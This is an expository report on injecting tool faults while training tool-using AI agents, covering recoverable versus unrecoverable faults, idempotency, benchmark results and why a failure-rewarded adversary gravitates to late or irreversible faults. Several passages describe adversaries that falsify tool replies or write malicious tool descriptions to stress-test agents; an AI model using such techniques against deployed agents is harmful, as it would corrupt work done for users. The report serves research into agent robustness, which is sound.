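# Keeping adversarially timed faults recoverable when training tool-using AI agents

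## Background: injecting faults while an agent learns to use tools

Fault injection means deliberately breaking part of a system to find out how the rest copes. Software engineers have long done this to servers and networks. Developers of AI agents now also do it during training, making some of an agent's tools fail so that it learns to carry on when the same thing happens in real use. Many developers time these faults at random. The alternative is to use an adversary, a second program that searches for the moments when a fault does the most damage. An adversary can become so good at this that the agent learns very little from the faults it picks.

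### Agents, episodes and rewards

A tool-using agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools over many steps. A tool is any function the model can call with a structured request, such as a flight search, a database query or a payment. The model writes some reasoning, calls a tool, reads the reply and repeats this until it gives a final answer. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, trained models to do this on TravelPlanner, a simulated travel agency with six search tools, where the model must produce an itinerary that fits the traveller's budget and preferences. The successful demonstrations they collected for the first stage of training averaged 9.2 tool calls.

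TravelPlanner's tools only look things up. In a stateful tool environment, tools make lasting changes, for example to a database row, a file or an account. The agent can't see the state directly. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) includes how each tool actually works and the health of each service in this hidden state. The agent sees only the conversation, the tool descriptions and the replies it has received so far, so when a tool breaks, it has to work out what happened from those replies.

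An episode, or rollout, is one attempt at a task. When it ends, a checking program or a second model scores it with a number called the reward. The simplest scheme gives one for complete success and zero for anything else, though Wu and colleagues also tried schemes with partial credit. If the tools keep state, the checker can examine the state the agent left behind instead of the text it wrote. In the test suite from *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025), a flight booking counts as a success if the reservation record has the status "confirmed" and the right passenger's name.

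Reinforcement learning uses these rewards to change the model's behaviour by trial and error. The model's choices are partly random, so two attempts at the same task usually differ. The training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the choices in well-rewarded attempts more likely, without anyone having to label which calls were good.

Whether an attempt counts as "well-rewarded" depends on what it is compared with. Group-relative training uses a simple standard, the model's other attempts at the same task. The algorithm scores each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the spread of the group's rewards. Training then makes choices from above-average attempts more likely and choices from below-average attempts less likely. Wu and colleagues used groups of eight attempts, and Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to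 Act under Noise*, used groups of 64.

### What a fault injector does

A fault injector is software that sits between the agent and its tools. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) built a typical one, MCP-Injector, in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*. It works with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, and appears to the agent as the tool server and to the real server as the agent. For each call, it reads the tool's name and arguments, determines whether to apply a fault and which one, applies it, and writes a log entry. Some faults stop the call before it reaches the real tool, and the injector can return its own error or never reply. Others let the call through and alter the reply, for instance by substituting a word.

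The injector also controls how long a fault lasts. A transient fault affects only one call, so retrying works, while a permanent fault affects every later call of the same kind. This difference matters when interpreting results such as those of Iannillo and colleagues, who drew their faults from the mix of failures reported in 1,774 open-source MCP repositories. Under these faults, the agents' average task-completion score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, and a model with 120 billion parameters kept no larger a share of its fault-free score than one with 20 billion. But permanent faults, which people are more likely to report, made up 91% of that mix by weight, and the agents could rarely get past them by retrying.

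### Three ways for a call to go wrong

A tool call can fail before it runs, in which case nothing has changed. It can also take effect but have its reply lost, or run and return a false reply.

The first two can look identical to the agent. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, built a sandbox of six simulated services in which the timeout is the same, byte for byte, whether the request never ran or ran and lost its reply. The agent should resend the request only if it never ran. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, describes an agent that updates a support ticket and hears nothing back. If it retries, it may apply the update twice. If it assumes success, it may leave the ticket unchanged, and if it stops, nobody knows whether the update was applied.

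*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes a split between two channels, one carrying what the agent sees and the other what happened on the server. In its example, a payment goes through but the reply is lost. Retrying is usually a sensible response to an error, but here it charges the customer a second time.

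When a reply goes missing, an agent can often check whether its action took effect before repeating it. In Li's tests, the strongest models, when told to perform every action exactly once, duplicated an action in only 0.5% of the episodes with a missing reply, compared with 18% for weaker models. Models therefore differ in their skill at checking first, which makes it reasonable to train.

False replies are harder to notice than explicit errors because nothing marks them as faults. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, put a fault layer around a set of stateful tools and compared explicit errors with replies that had the right format but the wrong content, such as a number moved by 20 to 60 percent or a list with one item missing. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error and 58.8% of trials with a false reply. The second figure somewhat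 overstates how well they detected false replies, since they also reported problems in 26.8% of trials with no fault.

### Training with faults

Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025) teach recovery by imitation in *PALADIN*. They took recorded sequences of tool calls, inserted failures, cut each recording off at the point of failure and had GPT-5 write a continuation that recovers. They then fine-tuned several models on more than 50,000 of these examples. One of the models, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, recovered after 89.68% of failures, up from 23.75%. Part of this gain came from the system looking up the most similar case in a bank of about 55 worked examples during the test. Without the lookup, the recovery rate dropped to 61.4%.

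Imitation requires somebody to write down the right continuation, but in reinforcement learning the agent has to find one itself, so training depends on some attempts turning out better than others. NoisyAgent, Chen and colleagues' method, uses reinforcement learning. During training it randomly replaces some tool replies with errors, truncated output or misleading content, and makes some simulated users vague or inconsistent. At most half of the attempts at any task contain such noise. The method makes the noise harder only once the agent succeeds nearly as often with it as without it.

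The results suggest that the amount of noise in training matters a great deal. Chen and colleagues tested a model with 8 billion parameters on food-delivery tasks from *AgentNoiseBench* (2026), a benchmark that disturbs both user requests and tool replies. The model succeeded in 16.0% of attempts after training without noise and in 21.5% after NoisyAgent training. When they put noise into every training attempt, the success rate was 13.25%, lower than with no noise. That version also did far worse than the others on undisturbed tasks. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to unstable training.

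Wu and colleagues found a similar limit with a cruder fault. During training, they made each tool call fail at random with a message that the tool was unavailable, then tested the model with every tool working. Failure rates of up to 5% per call did little harm. At 10%, the model learned more slowly and ended up clearly worse. Faults add up over a long episode. With nine calls per attempt, a 5% rate disturbs about 37% of attempts (1 − 0.95⁹) and a 10% rate about 61%. Wu and colleagues attribute the worse result to the agent completing too few attempts successfully to have reliable rewards to learn from.

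Neither experiment separated faults the agent could have repaired from those it could not, so the harm may come from the number of faults, their kind, or both. Training with faults can work at full scale, however. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes a large model whose developers gradually introduced tool failures and partial results during reinforcement learning. The model improved substantially under noisy conditions and did no worse on standard tests.

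### Who picks the moment

A fault schedule lists which faults occur at which steps of an episode. With a random schedule, as in NoisyAgent and ReliabilityBench, the injector decides at random whether to inject a fault at each call. MCP-Injector starts its random number generator from a stored seed, so the same sequence of calls meets the same faults again. Random schedules are simple, and agents can't easily predict them, but they aren't based on what the agent finds difficult, so many of the faults occur where it already copes.

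A scripted schedule sets in advance when each fault occurs. Zhou and colleagues always break the first tool call, so every model encounters the error at the same point. Li attaches each fault to a particular call, for example the second call that matches a given description. Scripts are common in tests because they make comparisons between models fair. They suit training less well, because an agent whose first call always fails may learn to expect faults only there. *Bench2Robust* (2026) covers an unusually wide range of faults, including out-of-date replies.

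The third option is to let an adversary choose the fault schedule. A minimax adversary is rewarded only for lowering the agent's score. This is appealing because the faults get harder as the agent improves. Two papers train an adversary alongside a model, though neither adversary decides when a tool should time out. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) uses a "polluter" that corrupts the text a model reasons from. It argues that as the model becomes harder to fool, the polluter has to find more effective corruptions, and the model gets better at spotting and repairing them. *AgentSafeEvo* (2026) applies joint training to tool use, with an attacker that writes malicious user requests, tool descriptions and tool output.

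*Evo-Attacker* (2026) comes closer to adversarial timing, because its adversary watches an agent's tool calls turn by turn and picks which replies to falsify, up to a fixed number per episode. But the agent under attack is not trained, since the purpose is to find weaknesses in finished systems. An adversary that times tool faults for an agent in training would combine the two designs. It would also have a known weakness of the minimax reward, which can favor unsolvable tasks. *COvolve* (2026), in which language models design whole environments to defeat an agent, uses that reward and leaves avoiding unsolvable levels to future work.

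### A booking with three spare calls

A small example makes the stakes of timing concrete. An agent has to book a flight for an employee, which takes six calls in a fixed order:

1. search for flights
2. read the company's travel policy
3. hold a seat
4. charge the card
5. issue the ticket
6. send the confirmation

Each episode allows at most nine tool calls, which is the call limit. The agent needs six when nothing fails, so it has three spare calls. The reward is one if the episode ends with a complete, correct booking and a single charge on the card, and zero otherwise. Three faults can occur.

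| Fault | What happens in the environment | What the agent sees | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | The call does not run | A timeout message | One call, since the agent must repeat it |
| Session reset | The call does not run, and all earlier calls come undone | A message that the session has expired | The failed call and every call before it |
| Lost acknowledgement | The call takes effect | The same timeout message | Nothing if the agent moves on; a second charge if it repeats the payment |

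A timeout uses up the same number of calls whenever it occurs. A reset wastes more calls the later it occurs, two on the second call and five on the fifth. In this example, the reset releases the seat and cancels the charge, so the agent can start again without paying twice. A lost acknowledgement uses up no extra calls by itself. If it happens on the search, the agent can simply search again. If it happens on the charge, the agent cannot tell from the message whether the card was charged, and the obvious response, charging it again, ruins the booking.

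An adversary rewarded only when the booking fails has no reason to prefer faults that the agent could repair. It can time a fault so that no sequence of calls would save the booking, after which a skilful agent and a careless one get the same reward. The problem is to let the adversary search for the moments when a fault tests the agent hardest while ensuring that the agent can still recover.

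## What it means for a fault to be recoverable

A fault is recoverable if some policy available to the agent would still complete the task from the state the fault leaves behind, using the tools, calls and permissions that remain. A policy is any rule for choosing the next call based on what has happened so far. A fault can be recoverable even if the agent in training hasn't yet found such a policy, and these are the faults worth training on.

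Planning researchers have long called an unrecoverable state a dead end. *What Matters in Hierarchical Search for Combinatorial Reasoning Problems?* (2024) defines a dead end as a state from which no feasible sequence of actions leads to the goal. It adds that identifying dead ends is NP-complete in many environments, so no known method does it quickly in general.

Tools can behave randomly, so the definition also needs a probability. In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) studied intensive-care patients with sepsis and distinguished dead ends, where a bad outcome is certain whatever the doctors do, from rescue states, where some choice of treatments makes a good outcome certain. Many states lie between these extremes.

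Their method assigns a value to each of these states. Suppose the reward is −1 if a patient's record ends in a bad outcome and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. The best achievable value of a state, V*, is then minus the smallest achievable probability of a bad outcome, so 1 + V* is the highest achievable probability of a good one. Dead ends are exactly the states where V* = −1.

The same number works for a tool-using agent. Let V(s, k) be the best achievable chance of success from state s with k calls left. A fault is unrecoverable if it leaves V at zero and fully recoverable if it leaves V at one. For values in between, the developer has to pick a threshold above which a fault counts as recoverable.

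### What recoverability depends on

Whether a fault is recoverable depends on the set-up, most simply on how many calls are left. The flight booking needs six calls and allows nine. A session reset on the third call leaves six, just enough to start again, but a reset on the fourth leaves five, so no policy can finish the booking.

Finding out what went wrong also uses up calls. *From Trace to Fix* (Huang and Lim, 2026) describes a programming task in which the agent had a budget of twelve units for checks and repairs. The agent used it up on eight checks and two repairs before it could confirm that either repair had worked, and the attempt scored zero.

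Whether a fault is recoverable also depends on the agent's tools and permissions. If the payment service goes down permanently, the agent can finish only with another way to pay. If the hold on the seat lapses and the remaining fares exceed what the agent may approve, the agent can't complete the booking, though a manager with the same tools could.

Whether a fault is recoverable also depends on the faults that come after it. After a reset on the third call, the booking has no spare calls left, so one more timeout makes it impossible. The reset is recoverable only if no other fault follows. *Maintenance Goals of Agents in a Dynamic Environment* (Baral, Eiter and colleagues) builds such a condition into its definition of a maintainable goal. Its parameter k is the length of time the agent must have without interference from the environment to get back to its goal.

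Without such a quiet period, the right repair may not be enough. *OBDD-based Universal Planning for Synchronized Agents in Non-Deterministic Domains* (2011) gives the example of a system whose operator can return it from any bad state to a good one, but whose environment can meanwhile push it from a bad state into permanent failure.

The fifth dependency, on what the agent knows, takes longer to explain. First, it helps to separate recoverability from three similar properties.

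### Reversible, retryable and solvable

A change is reversible if something can undo it. Irreversible changes are often harmless. *Where 'Ignoring Delete Lists' Works* (2011) examines standard test problems for planning programs, including one called Grid. Every action in Grid has an inverse except opening a lock, yet Grid has no dead ends, because an open lock never blocks the way to the goal. A reversible change, on the other hand, can still keep the agent from reaching its goal. The reset on the fourth call of the booking does no permanent damage, but the agent doesn't have enough calls left to redo the lost steps.

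A call is retryable if the agent can safely send it again. A flight search is retryable, but if the search service stays down for the whole episode, every retry fails and the fault is unrecoverable. A card charge isn't retryable if it went through and the reply got lost, because sending it again ruins the booking. That fault is still recoverable, since the agent can complete the booking by moving on to the ticket.

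Solvability describes a task before any fault occurs. The booking is solvable within nine calls, even if a reset on the fourth call makes it impossible to complete in one episode. A developer who checks only that every training task is solvable therefore cannot tell from this which faults are safe to inject.

*Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) uses "recoverability" differently, to mean a system's ability to choose a trustworthy saved state and a permitted next action, or to refuse to continue. A correct refusal counts as a success under that definition but not in this report, because the task remains unfinished. Stopping may still be the best thing an agent can do after an unrecoverable fault.

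### What the agent can know

When the card charge times out, the agent can't tell from the message whether the charge went through. Someone who can see the payment ledger knows to issue the ticket if it did and charge the card if it didn't. Both cases are therefore recoverable in fact, but the agent has to choose the same next step in both.

Let p be the probability, given everything the agent has seen, that the charge went through. If the agent has no way to find out, moving on succeeds with probability p and charging again succeeds with probability 1 − p. Its best chance of success is the larger of the two, which is one half when both cases are equally likely. No policy can do better, so training can't remove the gap between the agent and a person who sees the ledger.

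A fault is recoverable in fact if some plan works from the environment's actual state, even if other states would need different plans. It is recoverable on the agent's information if a single plan works from every state the agent can't yet rule out. That plan may include checks and depend on their results. If h is everything the agent has seen, its best chance of success is at most the average of V(s, k) over the states s consistent with h, weighted by their probabilities.

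A tool that reads the ledger would let the agent check whether the charge ran, using one extra call. Another tool may reveal this even if it wasn't designed to. If the ticketing tool refuses unpaid bookings, the agent can try to issue the ticket, and a refusal shows that the charge never ran. The failed charge, the refused ticket, a new charge, the ticket and the confirmation bring the total to eight calls, within the limit of nine. If the ticketing tool doesn't check for payment, the agent still has to guess whether the charge ran.

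*Replanning in Domains with Partial Information and Sensing Actions* (2014) describes this gap with an even smaller example. A hidden variable is either true or false, the only action flips it, and the goal is to make it true. The agent is never more than one flip from the goal, but it can never know whether it has reached it. The paper calls this a belief dead end, a state of knowledge from which the agent can never become certain that the goal holds.

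By that strict standard, a payment timeout is also unrecoverable if the agent can't look up the payment. A training reward also counts lucky guesses as successes, which can hide an agent's failure to check. If 90% of the payment timeouts in training are lost replies to payments that went through, an agent that always moves on without checking will complete 90% of those bookings, so it has little incentive to learn to use the ledger even when it can.

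### Measuring recovery with paired runs

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah et al., 2026) tests how well agents recover when a fault hits a call that changes something. It contains 36 business workflows in eight areas, including payments, databases and messaging, and reserves 12 for the final test. It pairs each attempt that has a fault with a fault-free attempt that uses the same random seed.

Each attempt with a fault is paired with a fault-free attempt at the same task, to separate agents that can't recover from agents that couldn't do the task in the first place. Among pairs in which the fault-free attempt succeeded, the main measure, the conditional recovery rate, is the share in which the attempt with the fault also succeeded. For example, the agents failed a workflow that replaces a stored file in all 240 fault-free attempts, so their failures on it under faults can't be used to measure recovery.

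In the main study, the fault was always a lost acknowledgement. Sah and colleagues ran 2,880 pairs with two small Llama models, two agent frameworks and three recovery methods. The agents succeeded in 83.54% of fault-free attempts, but their conditional recovery rate was 46.72%.

The simplest recovery method, naive retry, resends a call up to three times after any error. It produced duplicate effects, such as a second charge, in 53.33% of trials. The second method labels each call with an idempotency key, which lets the server recognise a repeated request and avoid carrying it out twice. This raised conditional recovery from naive retry's 42.77% to 53.49%, though with only 12 workflows the difference could be due to chance. The third method keeps a local journal of calls but can't check the server. Its conditional recovery was 43.89%, little better than naive retry.

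The keys worked only in the three of 12 workflows whose servers used them, and there every agent that could do the task recovered. Sah and colleagues later added server support for the keys to all 12 workflows and tested two commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2. Conditional recovery rose from 33.20% to 97.24%, with no duplicates. The models hadn't changed, so most of the earlier failures came from the servers' lack of support for the keys.

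*UndoBench* also sorts effects into three classes. Reversible effects can be undone, compensatable effects can be offset by another action, as a refund offsets a charge, and irreversible effects can be neither undone nor offset. With naive retry, the conditional recovery rates were 100% for the single reversible workflow, 33.27% for the compensatable ones and 48.05% for the two irreversible ones. Of the two irreversible workflows, agents recovered in all 74 counted trials of one that sends automated notifications and in none of the 80 trials of one that pages an engineer. There are too few workflows to rank the classes, but the notification workflow shows that an irreversible effect need not prevent recovery.

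Timing had a much clearer effect. Sah and colleagues also injected faults before and during the change, using the two commercial models and a fourth method that, before retrying, checks whether the change has happened. The table gives conditional recovery rates for the four workflows in which all three timings made sense.

| Recovery method | Before the change | During the change | After the change, reply lost |
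|---|---|---|---|
| Naive retry | 77.17% | 0% | 43.13% |
| Idempotency keys | 77.42% | 0% | 45.98% |
| Local journal | 76.68% | 0% | 45.57% |
| Check before retrying | 76.92% | 25.89% | 75.00% |

When a fault comes before the change, nothing has happened, so resending the call is safe and the methods hardly differ. A fault during the change leaves the work half done. A key on each call can't repair this because the task needs several changes to fit together. Checking first allowed recovery in one workflow, the launch of a new version of a cloud service. A public catalogue showed that the new version was already running, so the agent skipped that step and switched the traffic over. No method succeeded in the other three workflows.

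These results don't show whether those three faults were unrecoverable. Although one success is enough to show that a fault is recoverable, repeated failures may only mean that nobody tried the right policy. In one of the three cases, the version-control program Git stopped because the interrupted operation had left a lock file behind. An agent with permission to delete that file might have completed the task.

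### A workflow with no recoveries

One fault in the main study looks unrecoverable. Agents had to renew a business customer's service agreement in a customer database, and they succeeded in every fault-free attempt. After a lost acknowledgement, they recovered in 0 of 80 trials with naive retry and 0 of 80 with idempotency keys. The server ignored the keys, so each repeated request renewed the agreement again. Four other workflows also had no recoveries with either method.

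The fault was in fact easy to recover from, because the renewal had already gone through and the agent only had to leave it alone. When Sah and colleagues tested the method that checks before retrying, it recovered in all 80 trials. The check itself failed because the agent had no tool that could show whether the renewal had happened, and the method then correctly declined to retry.

It is harder to say whether the fault was recoverable given what the agent knew. Every fault in the main study came after the change, so an agent that never retried would always have been right. If some timeouts had come before the change with the same message, an agent that never retried would have left those agreements unrenewed.

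The results for faults before the change suggest that some clue other than the check, perhaps the wording of the error, helped the method that checks first, or the model, decide when to resend. Across all 12 workflows, the method recovered in 77.34% of the 759 counted trials with such faults. At most 320 of those trials came from workflows where its check could work, so if it had declined to retry in all the others, it could have recovered in at most about 42% of trials. In Li's sandbox, where the two timeouts are identical, that clue would not exist.

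Whether a fault is recoverable also depends on what counts as the agent. If the model decides whether to retry, it could have left the renewal alone, and the zero reflects a bad policy that training could improve. If the software around the model automatically resends every failed call, the model never gets that choice, and the fault was unrecoverable for it. A developer therefore has to test recoverability with the same automatic retries that will run during training.

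### A successful read that destroys data

An episode can also become hopeless without any fault. Huang and Lim describe an agent that had to recover missing records from a SQLite database, which saved recent changes in a separate file, the write-ahead log, before copying them into the main file. The log held the only copy of six records the agent needed.

The agent's first call listed both files. It then opened the database to read it, and the log disappeared. According to the SQLite documentation, when the last program using a database closes it, SQLite normally copies the log's contents into the main file and deletes the log. This usually loses no data, but here the records were lost. Damage to the log could have caused this, because SQLite verifies a checksum on each entry when it rebuilds its index of the log.

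The agent received no error. When it tried to back up the log a few calls later, the file was already gone. It later rebuilt a log, and the same kind of read deleted that one too. Near the end, it correctly explained what had been happening, but the attempt ran out of time after 97 tool calls and scored zero.

Under the definition, the task was still achievable just before that read. The agent could have copied the log first, or opened the database in read-only mode so that SQLite would leave the log in place. If the log was the only copy, every later state was a dead end, and the agent made more than 90 calls after the read. Fatemi and colleagues built a small navigation game in which a player who enters a dead end may similarly keep choosing moves for many steps before reaching the square that ends the game.

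Error messages are a poor guide to recoverability. In this example, the call that did the damage returned a normal result, and the failure became visible only much later. Cases like this also complicate fault injection. Suppose the agent had first tried to copy the log and an injected timeout had stopped the copy. The agent could recover from that timeout by trying again. If it instead read the database without retrying the copy, its own action would have caused the loss, but a developer who looked only at the final score might blame the timeout.

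### From one fault to a whole schedule

An adversary can inject several faults in one episode, so a developer needs to know whether any permitted sequence of them leads to a dead end. *Closure and convergence* (Arora and Gouda, 1993) addresses a similar problem in fault-tolerant computing. It defines tolerance of a class of faults by two conditions. Closure means that faults may push the system out of its normal states, but only into some larger set of states, however long the faults continue. Convergence means that the system returns to normal once the faults stop.

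The larger set is called the fault span, which Arora and Kulkarni define in *Detectors and Correctors*. Let S be a set of states from which the program works correctly. A set T is a fault span if it contains all of S and no program step or fault leads out of it. They also assume that only finitely many faults occur, because a program generally can't guarantee progress if faults never stop.

Arora and Kulkarni's definitions describe a finished program, but an agent in training makes mistakes and will sometimes reach a dead end by itself, as the database agent did. Convergence also has no deadline, whereas an episode has a call limit.

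The condition on faults carries over if the state includes the number of calls left. Let R be the set of states from which the agent can still succeed. A fault schedule keeps the episode recoverable if none of its faults takes the agent out of R. The agent may still leave R through its own errors, which training can correct.

Whether a fault meets this condition depends on when it occurs. Arora and Kulkarni represent each fault as an action with a guard, a condition that must hold before the action can occur, and the booking faults can be represented the same way. A timeout is safe if at least one spare call remains. A session reset at step k of the booking is safe if at least k spare calls remain, so with three left it may interrupt the third step but not the fourth. A lost acknowledgement on the payment is safe only if the agent can find out whether the charge went through and has enough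 calls left to do so.

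## Why an adversary rewarded for failure strikes late or at irreversible steps

A minimax adversary tends to pick faults that the agent can't repair. In many tool tasks, those faults come late in the episode or close to a step that no tool can undo. The argument for this has four premises:

1. The adversary gains exactly what the agent loses.
2. The agent's reward comes only at the end of the episode, one for success and zero for failure.
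3. At some moments, a fault leaves no way to complete the task.
4. Striking at those moments costs the adversary no more than striking at any other.

Suppose the adversary may inject one fault per episode. It always wins if the fault is unrecoverable, and otherwise wins only if the agent fails to recover. An unrecoverable fault is therefore at least as good for the adversary as any other, whatever the agent does, and strictly better than any fault the agent sometimes recovers from.

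By the same argument, the adversary's choice of faults should change during training. A novice agent fails after almost any fault, so at first the choice hardly matters. As the agent learns to recover, recoverable faults bring the adversary less and less reward, while unrecoverable ones bring as much as before, so the adversary should shift towards unrecoverable faults.

Nothing in the four premises mentions lateness. Whether the unrecoverable moments come late depends on the kind of fault.

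### A session reset does more harm at each step

In the flight booking, a session reset at step t leaves 9 − t calls, and starting again takes six. A reset at step 4, 5 or 6 therefore leaves too few calls to finish the booking, even though none of these resets has an irreversible effect.

A random schedule that is equally likely to reset any one of the six steps makes the task impossible in half of the episodes, whereas an adversary can make it impossible in all of them.

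The adversary doesn't need luck to find the fatal steps, because its payoff rises as its faults get closer to them. The table gives the agent's chance of completing the booking if it knows the procedure but wastes one call in ten, for instance by sending a malformed request, and has wasted none before the reset.

| Step of the reset | Calls left | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| No reset | 9 | 99% |
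| 1 | 8 | 96% |
| 2 | 7 | 85% |
| 3 | 6 | 53% |
| 4 | 5 | 0% |
| 5 | 4 | 0% |
| 6 | 3 | 0% |

An adversary that learns by trial and error would earn more reward from faults at step 3 than at step 2, so it would try later steps and find the ones where the agent never succeeds. Limiting it to one fault per episode would not stop it, since a single reset at one of those steps is enough to make the agent fail.

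Timeouts are different because each one uses up one call, whichever step it hits. The booking can still succeed after any three timeouts, but not after four. An adversary that can only inject timeouts therefore gains nothing by choosing when to inject them, although it does gain by injecting more.

Limited evidence from an experiment by Kraishan is consistent with this. Each episode had at most one fault and allowed up to 15 calls, while the reference solutions took a median of seven. Two fault-free attempts at the same task by the same model ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, and a timeout did not clearly lower that rate. Most of the timeouts came early, at a median of step 2, so the experiment provides little evidence about late ones.

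### A ticket issued on false data

Irreversible effects also create unrecoverable moments, even when the agent has calls left. Suppose the airline never changes or refunds a ticket, and the adversary can falsify one reply instead of resetting the session. The employee has to fly on Tuesday. The adversary alters the search results so that a Wednesday flight appears under Tuesday, and the agent reads the travel policy, holds a seat and pays.

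The outcome depends on when the agent sees the real date. *SSCBench* (2026), which examines how much fault-injection tests can prove, notes that later calls may contradict an injected error, contradict it only after it has influenced the agent's actions, or never contradict it. If the reply to the seat hold shows the real date, the agent can search again, hold the right seat and finish in eight calls. If the real date first appears on the ticket, the agent learns of the mistake at the fifth call, and none of its four remaining calls can fix it.

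The two mechanisms are separate, since raising the call limit addresses only one of them. With twelve calls instead of nine, the agent could recover from a single reset at any step, but no call limit would let it recover after booking the wrong ticket.

In this example the adversary struck early, with a false reply on the first call, but the damage became permanent late, when the agent bought the ticket. The adversary does best with a false reply that no later call contradicts before the purchase.

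Such a fault is sometimes recoverable when it strikes. If a second search would return the true date, an agent that double-checks before buying can still complete the booking. The fault is unrecoverable if no other call shows the true date, or if the adversary is allowed to falsify every reply that would show it.

*Callability Is Not Operability* (2026), a benchmark of tool interfaces, uses the term commit point for the moment when a tool's effect on the outside world becomes real. One of the faults it tests loses the reply just after that point. As the payment example showed, a lost reply is harmless to an agent that can look up what happened. In Li's measurements, agents duplicated the action in 11% of episodes when an immediate check would reveal what had happened, and in 66% when it would not, for instance because the change took effect only after the agent had checked.

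If nobody can reverse the duplicate, an adversary rewarded for failure would gain most from faults that defeat the check. But the danger comes partly from the tool. The duplicate rate for delayed changes fell from 61% to 9% when every tool that changed something accepted idempotency keys.

### A minimax adversary without limits

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) reports that a minimax adversary made a task impossible. The researchers trained an agent to control the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, while an adversary applied extra torque to each joint at every time step. At first the adversary could apply only a tenth as much torque as the agent. The researchers raised this limit over 300 training iterations until the two were equally strong, then continued training without further restraint.

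The minimax adversary then drove the agent's reward to zero and kept it there for the rest of training. In the same experiment, an adversary trained with PAIRED, which rewards regret instead of failure, kept the task solvable. Dennis and colleagues describe the same problem in mazes, where a minimax adversary can wall off the goal.

The hopper experiment supports the claim that a minimax adversary will make a task impossible when it can. It doesn't test timing, because the adversary acted at every step and only its strength changed. The hopper also earns reward as it moves, so an adversary can push a task towards impossibility even when some reward comes before the end of the task. When reward arrives has much more effect on the best moment to strike than on whether the adversary pushes towards impossibility.

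### When reward comes along the way

Suppose a fault shuts down all the booking tools for the rest of the episode. If the agent earns a point only for a complete booking, it loses the whole point whichever step the shutdown hits, so the adversary has no reason to wait. If the agent instead earns a sixth of a point as it completes each of six steps, it loses the whole point to a shutdown at step 1 but only a sixth to one at step 6, so the adversary should strike immediately. The adversary therefore tends to strike late only under certain combinations of faults and rewards.

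*Optimal Denial-of-Service Attack Energy Management over an SINR-Based Network* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2018) works out an attacker's best timing exactly in one simple setting. A sensor sends readings by radio to a distant computer, which uses them to estimate the state of a machine. The attacker can jam n out of T transmissions. Each reading that arrives resets the estimation error to its minimum, and the error grows whenever a reading is missing.

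The best time to jam a radio link depends on the attacker's reward, even when the attacker, its budget and the link stay the same. If only the error at the end counts, the attacker should jam the last n transmissions, because any reading that arrives after the jamming would repair the damage. If the average error over the whole period counts, it should jam n transmissions in a row in the middle.

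In the booking example, a late reset is worse because it destroys more work. The radio link example adds another reason for an adversary to strike late, because a late jam leaves less time for repair than an early one, even if the agent does nothing clever.

### Timing attacks by the agent's confidence

Researchers began to study the timing of attacks on learning agents with video games. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, asked when an attacker should act if it wants to do so rarely, to avoid detection. Their attacker makes small changes to the pictures the agent sees. For an episode of L steps, they state the problem as follows:

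minimise R₁(s̄₁, …, s̄_L) over b₁, …, b_L and δ₁, …, δ_L

subject to s̄ₜ = sₜ + bₜδₜ, bₜ ∈ {0, 1} and Σ bₜ ≤ Γ

Here sₜ is the true picture at step t, δₜ is the change the attacker could make to it, and s̄ₜ is the picture the agent sees. The switch bₜ is one if the attacker strikes at step t and zero otherwise. R₁ is the agent's expected total reward from the first step on, and Γ is the largest number of strikes allowed. An adversary that times tool faults faces the same problem, with a timeout or a false reply in place of the altered picture.

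An exact solution is out of reach for long episodes. There are 2^L ways to set the switches, and every strike changes what the agent sees afterwards. Lin and colleagues therefore used a shortcut, which they call the strategically-timed attack. At each step, it computes

c(sₜ) = max π(sₜ, a) − min π(sₜ, a)

where π(sₜ, a) is the probability that the agent takes action a, and the maximum and minimum run over all actions. The attacker strikes when c reaches a threshold, and changes the picture so that the agent takes the action it liked least.

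In Pong, a table-tennis game, the agent has no strong preference between moving up and down when the ball is far away, so c is small and a strike has little effect. Once the ball is about to reach the paddle, c is large because only one move will do, and a strike loses the point. Across five Atari games, striking at an average of 25% of the steps lowered the agent's score as much as striking at every step.

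The shortcut finds decisive moments, which need not be late ones. In Pong, they recur each time the ball comes back. The shortcut also doesn't account for what the agent could do after a mistake, because c measures only how sure the agent is about its next action. An agent that has learned the fixed order of the booking is nearly certain of its next call at every step, so its c stays close to one. The shortcut therefore doesn't distinguish a reset at step 1, which requires one extra call, from a reset at step 6, which requires six and is fatal.

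### When learned adversaries strike

Later researchers trained adversaries by reinforcement learning and recorded when they struck. One of the clearest cases of late striking comes from cryptography. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Eavesdropping in BB84 Quantum Key Distribution* (Bagunu, 2026) simulates two parties who exchange a secret key as a stream of photons. Eavesdropping disturbs the photons, so the parties check the error rate after each of ten blocks and abandon the session if it is too high. The eavesdropper learned when to listen and was penalized heavily for being caught.

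Bagunu trained eavesdroppers with three learning algorithms. In sessions where they escaped detection, all three attacked more often in the last block than in the earlier ones, by factors of 1.3, 2.1 and 2.5. Bagunu explains that an eavesdropper caught in the last block has no later blocks to lose. When the number of blocks varied at random between 5 and 15, this increase disappeared and the eavesdroppers attacked most at the start.

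The eavesdropper waits because striking early carries a penalty, which violates the fourth premise. A fault adversary faces no such penalty, so hiding the end of the episode would help less against it. If the booking's call limit varied at random from 7 to 12, a reset at step 1 would never be fatal, while a reset at step 6 would be fatal five times out of six. The adversary could no longer be sure of causing a failure, but striking later would still improve its chances.

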